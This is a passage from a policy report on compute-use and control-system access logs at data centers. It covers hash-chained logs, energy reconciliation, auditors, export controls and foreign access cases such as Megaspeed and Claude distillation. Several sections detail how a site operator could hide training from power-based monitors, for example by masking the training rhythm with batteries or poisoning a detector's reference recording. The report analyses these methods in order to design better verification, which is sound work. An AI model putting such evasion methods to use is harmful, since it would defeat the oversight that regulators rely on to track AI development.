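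*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between checking a country's declared computing and looking for undeclared computing. Undeclared computing is harder to find, even at a known data center.

The main threat to control-system access logs is an intruder erasing evidence, since a site operator normally wants a complete record of who signed in to its power and cooling controls. With compute-use logs, the company keeping the log may itself have something to hide, such as a profitable customer it should have turned away.

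### Detecting altered entries

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, often 32 bytes long. The same record always produces the same code, but changing one digit in the record produces a very different code. With a good hash function, finding a second record that produces the same code is impractical.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the reseller changed 500 to 50 in entry 812, that entry's hash would no longer match the one stored in entry 813. Correcting entry 813 would change its hash too, so the reseller would have to redo every later entry.

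A company that controls its own log can alter an entry and quickly recompute all the hashes that follow, so the hash chain alone does not prevent tampering. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log of this kind for biosecurity screening, acknowledges this weakness. The remedy is for the company to regularly give an outsider the latest hash and the number of entries. Without that number, the company could cut off the end of the log and present the rest as complete.

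The outsider must be independent of the company that keeps the log. Amazon's CloudTrail service produces hashes to protect its customers' logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that relying on them still requires trusting Amazon. The hashes would be little use in an investigation of Amazon itself.

A year of daily hashes would take about 12 kilobytes and reveal almost nothing about customers. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces the technique to work by Haber and Stornetta in 1991, and a public system of such logs now helps protect the certificates that identify websites. Auditors can check an entry without downloading the whole log. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach showed that a log of 80 million events needs 3 kilobytes of proof. At the rate estimated earlier, a cloud provider with 100,000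 accelerators would take more than four years to create that many job records.

A hash protects an entry from changes only after the hash is lodged, so an entry that was false from the start will still match its hash. Regulators should require hashes anyway, because they cost almost nothing and would force a dishonest company to decide within a day what to hide, long before it knew which customers an investigator would ask about.

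### Comparing the log with the electricity meter

The grid connection itself supplies one check on whether a compute-use log is complete. Chips need electricity, and the utility measures how much the site takes. An auditor can compare that figure with the electricity that the logged compute should have used, a method known as energy reconciliation:

**Unexplained energy = metered energy − (logged accelerator-hours × average power per accelerator × facility overhead)**

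The metered energy must include both grid power and on-site generation. The average power includes each accelerator's share of its server's power draw. The facility overhead is a multiplier for cooling and electrical losses.

Suppose each of the cloud provider's 45,000 accelerators at the hypothetical 100 MW site draws 1.6 kW, or 2 kW after multiplying by an overhead of 1.25. If they all run for a 30-day month, the log should show 32.4 million accelerator-hours, which would account for 64,800 megawatt-hours (MWh). The bank's servers use another 7,200 MWh, which the auditor must subtract using a separate meter.

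If the cloud provider's log left out a customer who used 4,500 accelerators all month, 6,480 MWh would be unexplained, or 9% of the site's electricity, and an auditor would probably notice. Nobody would notice if the log left out only the software firm's weekend use, because the gap would be 48 MWh, less than 0.1% of the month's total.

The method can detect only gaps larger than its own errors, which come from several places:

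- **The meter:** The best billing meters are accurate to 0.1%, and other common classes to 0.2% or 0.5%, according to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*.
- **Average power:** A server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips has a rating of 10.2 kW, but even the heaviest jobs average no more than 76% of that. Lightly used chips draw much less.
- **Cooling:** If hot weather raised the overhead from 1.25 to 1.30, the expected electricity use would rise by 4%. At the hypothetical site, that is as much as 1,800 accelerators would use.
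- **Generators and batteries:** An unmetered generator could power chips that appear nowhere in the calculation. A battery shifts consumption from one period to another and wastes some energy.
- **Other equipment:** Storage, networking and ordinary servers use electricity without adding accelerator-hours.

The utility's meter is therefore the auditor's smallest problem. Separate meters for cooling, generators and each tenant would remove much of the remaining uncertainty. They would also help auditors find hidden equipment, because the readings on all of a circuit's branches should add up to the reading upstream. In data from the Caltech campus, Parshall found that meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load.

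Utilities already use this method against theft. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility, BC Hydro, located the missing power by comparing readings from feeder lines with those from customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. A site operator that concealed a row of servers could be caught the same way. A hidden job on servers the auditor knows about is harder to find, because the electricity goes where the auditor expects.

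### How much could a small error hide?

A small share of a very large site's power can still run a lot of computing. At a 1 gigawatt (GW) site, for example, 5% of the load is 50 MW. Parshall estimates that an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kW in practice, and that cooling adds between 30% and 110%. If cooling and other overhead add 40%, each chip accounts for 1.4 kW, and 50 MW can run about 36,000 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each and 40% utilization, they would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked US order, in about 81 days.

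Newer chips make the problem worse. A server with eight NVIDIA B200s is rated at about 14.3 kW and computes about as much as 18 H100s. On the same assumptions, 50 MW of B200s would match about 56,000 H100s and reach the threshold in 51 days.

| Unexplained share of a 1 GW site | Power | Time to reach 10^26 operations with H100s | Time with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 MW | 81 days | 51 days |
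| 2% | 20 MW | 203 days | 129 days |
| 1% | 10 MW | 405 days | 257 days |

At a 100 MW site, a 5% error is only 5 MW, and the same training would take more than two years on the H100s that 5 MW could power. Checking logs against energy use is therefore least effective at the largest sites, where developers are most likely to train powerful models.

### Hiding work behind an honest-looking meter reading

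In 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified." That claim is reasonable if the company cooperates, but later measurements suggest that it is much too optimistic if the company wants to cheat.

An operator can cheat because some operations use more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on NVIDIA A100 chips. A 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. An operator could declare some work, run it with as little energy as possible, and use the energy saved to run hidden 8-bit operations, which took as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

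If *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, the energy available for hidden work limits it to:

**Hidden share = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26**

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when idle. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. An A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so this second limit is 2 × (1 − *h*). The two limits meet when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. At that point, the power reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the chip could have done at the declared precision.

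That is a worst case, and real programs may not be able to achieve it. But in a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using no more energy than a run with no hidden work.

An auditor could lower the worst case from 116% to 34% by rerunning the declared work to measure its energy use. If the hidden work also had to resemble a real language model running, the figure would fall to about 7%, and better knowledge of idle power would bring it to 5.9%. However, the auditor would need an independent way to observe the chip's clock speed, and none is ready to use. Without one, rerunning the work would leave the worst case near 100%.

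All these figures come from the built-in sensors of individual A100s, and the researchers did not calculate a figure for a whole data center. If the 5.9% figure applied to a 1 GW site with about 714,000 H100s, hidden work could reach 10^26 operations in about four weeks, although 8-bit arithmetic is poorly suited to training a leading model. Energy reconciliation can catch large mistakes and crude fraud, but it would not stop a skilled operator from hiding a major training run.

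### Looking for the rhythm of training

A faster meter might reveal hidden training even when the total energy looked right, because the power draw of a large training run rises and falls about once a second. In the earlier simulations of site-wide power, Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter needed to take at least two readings a second to detect this pattern. Ordinary billing meters record every 15 minutes or every hour. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) reports that some large sites have faster equipment. ERCOT requires readings at least every ten seconds, which may still be too slow. Dominion requires permanent power-quality meters and at least 90 days of detailed records, which might be good enough.

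The simulations also covered operators who tried to hide the rhythm. The most effective approach was to vary the amount of work in each training step, which hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In a test on a small model, the disguise that best evaded a full day of monitoring increased the compute needed for training by 93%.

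Batteries are a more practical obstacle. A battery between the chips and the meter could flatten the swings in power draw without slowing the training. An operator might install one for honest reasons, because grid regulators want data centers to smooth their demand. A rule requiring smoother demand to protect the grid could therefore make training harder to detect. The regulator could avoid this by requiring a second meter between the battery and the chips.

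Kimpson tested a method that compares a chip's current with a reference recording of permitted work. On the one chip tested, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. But a dishonest operator could corrupt the recording by including very little training in it. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of disguised training and raised no extra false alarms that might have warned an auditor. To prevent this, an auditor would need to control the site's workload while recording the reference, which would be difficult at a site full of paying customers.

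### Evidence from the chips

With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself and the software it is running, using a secret key built in by the manufacturer. An auditor can check the signature against the manufacturer's records, which can show that a genuine chip is running approved logging software. This makes readings harder to fake than if the auditor accepted a file from the site operator.

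Baker and colleagues say that some of the necessary security features are already common, but that using them to verify what a chip has done poses unsolved technical problems. Attestation also cannot prove that a list of chips is complete. If a site operator left 2,000 accelerators off the list, the auditor would still receive valid signatures from every accelerator on it.

A more ambitious idea is to put a tamper-resistant counter on each chip to record how many operations the chip performs. Ansari notes that the H100 already has performance counters, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. New security circuits might occupy less than 1% of the chip, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the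 feature. A grid condition adopted now could not rely on such counters until the 2030s, and even then many older chips would still be running.

### Evidence from the network

An auditor could also monitor the data that enters and leaves a site. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway that would hash all this traffic and send only the hashes to the auditor. The auditor could later choose some hashes and require the company to submit the original data to a secure facility. Computers there would test whether the company's declared work could have produced that data.

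Random sampling reduces the work of checking the records. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, no matter how many records there were. The gateway would make it hard to send a hidden model out over the network once it was trained, but would not stop anyone from training one.

The researchers have specified the device but not built it. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The company would have to store all the original data for as long as the rule required, which is a far greater burden than keeping one record per job. The design also works poorly for a site that rents out machines, because the cloud provider often cannot read its customers' data. Each customer would have to store its own data and hand it over on request.

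### Inspections and repeated calculations

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to confirm that the declared training produced the fingerprinted model. This idea became important in research on AI treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals. Seven included on-site inspectors, six included challenge inspections, and three included repeating declared work.

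Repeating a calculation shows whether the company described its work correctly. That matters for a treaty that permits some kinds of training and forbids others, but a minimal compute-use log records only who used the chips and for how long. Demanding customers' code and data to repeat their calculations would be excessive for checking such a log. A repeated calculation may also give slightly different results even if everyone is honest, so inspectors need to know how much variation to accept.

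An inventory of the chips is a more useful starting point. The cloud provider's 45,000 accelerators supply 32.4 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month, and the log should account for every hour as rented, used by the provider, idle or under repair. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a related method, compute accounting, which compares declared operations with the total that the chips could have performed. According to the paper, a training run declared as 10^25 operations might really take 1.5 × 10^25, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Counting hours instead of operations avoids this problem.

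If the inventory is complete, a provider hiding a job would have to record it as idle time, repairs or somebody else's work. Power readings would help expose false claims of idleness, since in the A100 experiments an idle chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, while a chip busy with training drew about 370 watts.

An inspector looking for use missing from the log should sample the machines instead. The inspector could choose accelerators at random, see whether they were busy, and then look up who was supposed to be using them. If a hidden job occupied 5% of the accelerators, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding it. Finding the software firm's 500 accelerators with the same confidence would take about 270 checks, all made during that weekend. The site operator must not know about the checks in advance, or it could pause the job.

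The provider might still name a false customer. Financial auditors check for a similar problem by asking a company's customers and banks to confirm what the accounts show. A compute auditor could similarly ask a sample of customers whether they had rented the accelerators listed under their names. This would quickly expose an invented customer, but not a customer that was colluding with the provider.

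Employees are another source of evidence, since data centers need people to install and repair machines and answer customers' complaints. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues also expect that companies or governments could get around most technical checks until research advances substantially. A regulator writing a rule today should therefore rely mainly on inventories, meters, surprise checks and protection for whistleblowers.

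### Who should do the auditing?

The best auditor for control-system access logs may be a poor choice for compute-use logs, because the two audits require different skills and reveal different secrets to the auditor.

| Possible auditor | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The utility | It has the meter readings and understands electrical loads | It knows little about computing, and the site may be one of its biggest customers |
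| NERC's regional bodies | They already audit compliance with grid standards, including cybersecurity standards | Their role is grid reliability, which gives them little reason to check who rents chips |
| A private assessor | It can hire computing specialists and promise confidentiality | It may depend on the company it audits for future business |
| A security agency | It is good at detecting deception and can compare the log with secret intelligence | It may want far more information than the rule requires, and customers may not trust it |

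If NERC adopts a standard that requires control-system access logs, its regional bodies would be the natural choice to check them. They could compare the sign-in records with staff and vendor lists and check that the hashes match. The outside attestation that the Institute for Progress proposes could reduce their workload.

Private assessors would be better suited to checking compute-use logs. The work requires people who understand job schedulers, accelerators and cloud contracts, and who can examine customer lists without passing them to the government. The utility should send its meter readings directly to the assessor so that the site operator cannot edit them. The cloud provider and the reseller would also have to give the assessor access to their records.

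A security agency could help with a few suspicious cases, but it should not run the routine audits. An agency looking for foreign spies has a reason to keep as much data as possible and to hide how it reached its conclusions. An honest customer would then find it hard to challenge a mistake.

Private assessors have an incentive to avoid upsetting the company that pays them. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the assessor, collecting the fee from the company, and appointing a different firm every few years. It could also test assessors by having a cooperative provider leave a known job out of its log. An assessor that repeatedly failed to find such jobs would lose its approval.

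## Would the logs reveal foreign or adversarial access?

An honestly kept compute-use log would reveal a foreign company that rented chips in its own name, but usually not one that rented through somebody else. It would be little help against an intruder. An American grid rule also would not apply to chips abroad, and in the best-known cases of Chinese companies renting restricted chips, the chips were in Southeast Asia.

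### Four kinds of access

At the hypothetical 100 MW site, a German carmaker might rent 1,000 accelerators from the cloud provider to simulate crashes. That is lawful, and most foreign customers are presumably similar. A company under US financial sanctions, which American firms may not serve, might also try to open an account or, if it expected the provider to refuse, get a permitted customer, such as a reseller in Singapore, to rent the chips on its behalf. A foreign intelligence service might break into the provider's systems instead of renting.

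| Kind of access | Record most likely to show it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful foreign customer | The compute-use log, together with the customer's verified identity | When the rental begins |
| A customer the provider may not serve | The same records, compared with sanctions lists and ownership data | Before the rental begins if the provider screens customers, otherwise at the next check |
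| A forbidden user behind a permitted customer | The intermediary's own records, since the provider's log names only the intermediary | Weeks or months later, if an investigator asks and the intermediary answers truthfully |
| An intruder | The control-system access log, or the login records of a stolen account | The entry appears at once, but staff may take months or years to recognize it as hostile |

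Florida's restriction on foreign power customers would affect none of the four, because none of them buys the site's electricity.

The last column shows when the company keeping the records could know, but the government might find out much later. If the provider kept the log until a court ordered its release, officials would need a reason to ask for it, which a well-run front company would not give them.

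Unlike an identity check at sign-up, a log remains useful when a customer's legal status changes. If the Commerce Department restricted a customer halfway through a contract, the provider could work out from the log how much compute the customer had already used and which machines it still held. But the provider cannot tell from the log which foreign customers it must refuse, because that depends on sanctions and export law, and export law only partly covers renting compute.

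### The gap in export controls

US export controls apply mainly when a product, software or technical information moves to another country or changes hands there. When a company in Shanghai runs a job on a chip in Malaysia, it sends data and receives results, but the chip stays in its rack. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 and 2014 that such rentals were not subject to export controls. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the department took a similar view of software on American servers, as long as foreign users could run the program without downloading it.

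A data center could therefore generally rent a Chinese company a chip that nobody could ship to that company without a license, though there were exceptions. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) warns that remote access to controlled technology can count as an export, and that Americans may need a license to support certain activities.

The Biden administration tried to control the export of models that customers trained in the cloud. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some AI models. Under the accompanying guidance, a cloud provider could be aiding a violation if a customer trained a controlled model and exported it without a license. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports that providers were to ask, in such cases,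 whether the customer intended to export the model. That question would have been relevant to the software firm in the earlier example, whose foreign client received a finished model without using the chips itself. But the government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The Trump administration has attached conditions to chip sales instead. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out terms for licenses to sell certain chips to China. Applicants must list any remote end users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or who have an ultimate parent company there. This is the closest the US government has come to asking for the names of the people who use rented compute. But applicants supply the list before the chips leave the United States, so it covers intended users rather than the actual users a compute-use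 log would record.

The November 2026 rule also controls chips, by requiring a license to export them to overseas data centers that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement also applies if a data center changes its use later, even when the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centers that already supplied such customers have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." That threat should matter to any company that needs newer chips to stay in business.

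A separate part of the rule covers five countries where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any of them unless the receiving company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

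A large data center would find it hard to comply with the rule without a compute-use log, although the rule does not require one. The compute threshold appears to apply to the total a site supplies to all the companies the rule covers. Ten Chinese customers with 100 accelerators each would together exceed the limit of about 750. To notice this, the site operator would need to know how many accelerators each customer had and where its ultimate parent was headquartered. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers and social media users. A data center relying on that exemption would need evidence of the kind of work being run, which a minimal log does not include.

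### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let Commerce regulate the rental itself. As Freshfields describes the bill, remote access occurs when a foreign person uses an item under US jurisdiction over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. That definition seems to cover a company in Shanghai whether the chips it uses are in Virginia or Malaysia. The bill leaves Commerce to decide which countries and chips to restrict. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

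The bill has had wide support but does not appear to have become law. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. On July 30, Freshfields said a Senate vote was still pending and suggested that the bill might pass as part of the annual defense authorization act.

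The Senate's interest grew in November because of a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed, a company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Huang briefly lost his job over it. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported on November 24 that many Republicans expected a bill tightening chip controls, possibly with enough votes to override a veto. This suggests momentum, but also that Congress had not yet acted.

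The grid condition would apply to sites in the United States, where Chinese companies can usually rent chips legally, while the November export rule applies abroad, where American grid regulators have no authority. A compute-use log in Virginia could therefore show how much compute Chinese companies were using there, but it would seldom reveal a violation. If the Remote Access Security Act passed and Commerce used its new powers domestically, the same log could become evidence of a crime.

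Providers may also hesitate to share what they already know. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would allow providers to report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors said companies needed "legal clarity" to report bad actors. If that is right, requiring providers to keep more records would achieve little until they were also free to share them.

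### Documented cases of foreign use

Reuters reported in August 2024 that at least 11 Chinese organizations had sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services. Four of them named Amazon's cloud in public tender documents and used it through Chinese intermediaries. One of the buyers, Shenzhen University, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on access to servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The purchase was apparently lawful because it involved no chip exports.

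Amazon has data centers in many countries, and a US grid condition would cover only the American ones. Even at those, the account holder in the log would probably have been the intermediary. The purchase was also tiny. At $2 an accelerator-hour, $28,000 buys 14,000 hours, a little over half of what the software firm used over its weekend, and prices in 2024 were generally higher. Any threshold meant to exempt small customers would have exempted the university too. Reuters found the purchase because Chinese public institutions publish their tenders, which a private company or a secret military project would not do.

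Large Chinese companies have also rented American chips in their own names. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was renting advanced Nvidia chips in the United States from Oracle. Those sites presumably drew power from the American grid, and a log there would have listed ByteDance or a subsidiary as the customer. But Oracle already knew this customer and could lawfully serve it, so officials would mainly have learned from the log how much compute ByteDance was using.

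The biggest deals have been in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centers across the region and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia*. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported more Nvidia chips after that, worth $787 million according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

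On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they would help divert chips to unauthorized users, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, points out that the listing may not stop Megaspeed from buying less powerful hardware.

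Megaspeed's data centers draw their power from Asian grids, so an American grid condition would not have applied to them. A Malaysian or Thai condition might have revealed the names of the Chinese companies, since Megaspeed seems to have sold to them directly, but Megaspeed itself would have kept the log.

An electricity meter might be a better test of whether chips had gone missing. If each accelerator and its share of a server cost $40,000, $787 million would buy nearly 20,000 of them, and at 2 kW each they would draw about 39 MW. If someone had shipped the chips on to China, most of that load would not appear on the data center's meter, whatever the log contained. A utility could check this without learning who the data center's customers are.

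A smaller case in Indonesia would have been easier to trace. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought the servers and was renting out the capacity. Indosat knew its customer, so a compute-use log in Indonesia would have listed INF Tech. The deal was also about three times the size that now triggers the American export rule, even if each Blackwell chip is counted as no more powerful than the accelerators in the earlier example.

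Nvidia has started to limit overseas cloud rentals of its GPUs to Chinese customers. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the company's overseas cloud partners face a 51% non-Chinese quota. If Nvidia applies the quota to capacity or hours, a partner will need something close to a compute-use log to prove that it complies. Nvidia can demand such a log in countries where American grid regulators cannot, although it also profits from every chip it sells to the same partners.

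Some Chinese buyers do not need to rent compute because they have their own chips. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that universities obtained the hardware despite US restrictions. Logs at a foreign data center would not record the use of chips on a university's own campus.

Fraudulent accounts at American AI companies pose a different problem, because the foreign user wants answers from a finished model. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. They used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than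 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Much of this computing probably took place on the American grid, but a log organized by accelerator would have listed Anthropic as the user. A log organized by API account would have contained 24,000 misleading entries, averaging about 670 exchanges each. The total compute would not have stood out either. If each exchange took one second on one accelerator, 16 million exchanges would add up to about 4,400 accelerator-hours, less than a fifth of what the software firm used in its weekend. Long answers would take more time, but the compute would still be far less valuable than what the developers were seeking. Anthropic identified the developers partly by linking accounts through internet addresses and request details, which a minimal compute-use log would not contain.

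### Intruders and stolen accounts

An intruder can tamper with a site's power or cooling controls without using any accelerators. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that in October 2026 attackers broke into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperatures, forcing the affected stores to discard stock. Data centers have their own cooling and building-management systems, which the paper lists among the systems that foreign adversaries may attack.

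WilmerHale also notes warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored groups are gaining access to infrastructure networks so they can cause disruption in a later crisis. In February 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI described how a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had done this, keeping access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies thought the group might be able to interfere with the heating and air conditioning in server rooms, among other things. It relied heavily on valid accounts and on tools already in the network, so its activity resembled ordinary administration.

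Control-system access logs are useful against a group like this. One entry might show that a cooling technician's account had signed in at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar address. Once investigators knew the account was compromised, they could find everything else it had done at the site and look for the same address in other sites' logs. But a stolen password produces a normal-looking entry, so somebody has to compare the log with work schedules and vendor lists. The site operator would also have to keep the log for years, since one year of records would not go back to the start of a five-year intrusion.

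A compute-use log would contain almost nothing about such an intruder. If the intruder turned off the cooling, the log would show customers' jobs stopping, but the staff would probably have noticed the heat by then.

An intruder who wants computing power is more likely to appear in a compute-use log, but under a victim's name. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to access its AI services and of selling that access to others. A log of those services would have attributed the use to the customers. The log could still have helped if it showed a sudden jump in one customer's use, which would be a reason to call that customer. Login records would have been more useful for finding the thieves.

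By autumn 2026, this kind of access was contributing to a rise in cyberattacks. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. At a model provider's data center, a compute-use log might show the account the reseller used but not the attackers, who would be the reseller's customers. Attackers using open models could run them on their own machines and never appear in the provider's records.

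An intruder with full control of a cluster could also start jobs without logging them, and the electricity meter would reveal the theft of compute only if it were very large.

For intruders, the Institute for Progress's proposal is therefore a much better fit than a rule on compute-use logs.

### Is foreign use worth preventing?

Most foreign use is harmless and profitable. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the German carmaker's 1,000 accelerators would bring the cloud provider about $17.5 million a year. The carmaker would also build its software around American chips and tools, which would make it more likely to keep buying them.

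The case for allowing Chinese use is more controversial. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that renting out chips gives the United States more control than selling them. A provider can cut off a rented chip at any time and see how much compute each customer uses, whereas a chip shipped to China can't be recalled. A complete ban could cost American companies business and encourage Chinese developers to build their own supply or rent elsewhere. Egan and Heim therefore preferred monitoring and targeted limits. Jensen Huang has made a similar argument about chip sales, warning that keeping Nvidia out of China would surrender the market to Chinese rivals, though he has an obvious commercial interest.

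Supporters of restrictions reply that the controls make little sense if a customer can get around them by renting chips. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), by FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, calls the gap a "dangerous loophole" because adversaries can use chips online that they are not allowed to acquire physically. The controls are meant to limit the compute available to Chinese developers, and a rented chip adds as much to that supply as a purchased one while the rental lasts.

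Downing reported in November 2026 that Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent Nvidia chips abroad and to buy models that complied with US rules, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. The high price suggests that the restrictions are making compute scarcer for Chinese buyers, although some sellers evidently still supply them.

The argument that renting gives the United States visibility is weaker than it sounded in 2023. Amazon could see how much compute its account holders used, but the public learned about Shenzhen University from Chinese tender documents. A provider's information about its customers helps the government only if the provider knows who is behind the large accounts and passes that on. Compute-use logs with verified owners would partly fix this, so they would be most valuable under a policy that allowed foreign customers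 and monitored the biggest ones. Under a complete ban, law-abiding Chinese companies would leave, while those willing to break the law would rent under other names. The logs would then list fewer Chinese customers, and officials would struggle to tell how much Chinese use had stopped.

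## What monitoring would the logs make possible, and what would they expose?

Besides identifying foreign customers, officials could use compute-use logs to investigate accidents, check AI developers' claims about their training runs, or monitor every customer continuously. The more ambitious uses need more data and reveal more about customers who have done nothing wrong.

### Five uses, from the least data to the most

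| Use | Records needed | Who would receive them |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing an incident afterwards | Minimal entries for a few accounts | An investigator, once something has gone wrong |
| Reporting very large jobs | Running totals and verified identities for the biggest customers | A regulator, when a customer passes the threshold |
| Checking a developer's declarations | All of one developer's jobs, matched to the models it says it trained | An auditor or regulator |
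| Verifying an agreed pause or limit | Every job at every site the limit covers, with its purpose and the model involved | An auditor, and perhaps a foreign government |
| Continuous surveillance of customers | All of the above in near real time, plus chip telemetry or the text customers send to models | A government agency |

If the model that the software firm trained over its weekend later caused harm, the reseller's log would prove that the firm's account held 500 accelerators for 48 hours, but investigators would need the firm's own files to prove that the harmful model came from that job. Logs are much less useful without a suspect. If a dangerous model appeared online anonymously, investigators could only ask providers for a list of every customer who had used enough compute to train it in the preceding months, and almost everyone on that list would be innocent.

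A regulator could learn from reports of very large jobs who had enough compute to train a powerful model, but not what the model could do. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

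A reporting threshold of 10^26 would therefore have missed some of the strongest models of 2026. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. On the assumptions used earlier, that is about 7 million accelerator-hours, which the cloud provider's 45,000 accelerators could supply in under a week. The reseller's three-month rental would be about 60% of the lower threshold and 6% of the higher one. Lowering the threshold would cover a larger number of capable models, but also more ordinary customers, and regulators would have to lower it again as algorithms improved.

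A provider's log could also expose a false declaration. If a developer claimed to have trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations on one provider's chips, but its account had used only half that much, the claim would be wrong. Usage above the declared amount would be weaker evidence, because an account that had used 6 × 10^25 operations might have spent the rest on experiments. Heim and colleagues add that a provider cannot, without access to the developer's code and data, verify finer details such as what data the developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test.

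Continuous surveillance would give officials the earliest warning, because a classifier could flag an unexpected training run in time for someone to stop it. But officials could not tell from telemetry why the customer was training the model. If they wanted to know, they would ask for the customer's files and messages, which at a chatbot company would include the private questions of millions of people.

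Control-system access logs support only the first of these uses, and only when an incident involves a site's power or cooling. They mostly record technicians' working hours and mistakes, which their employers usually record already.

### Could the logs verify a slowdown?

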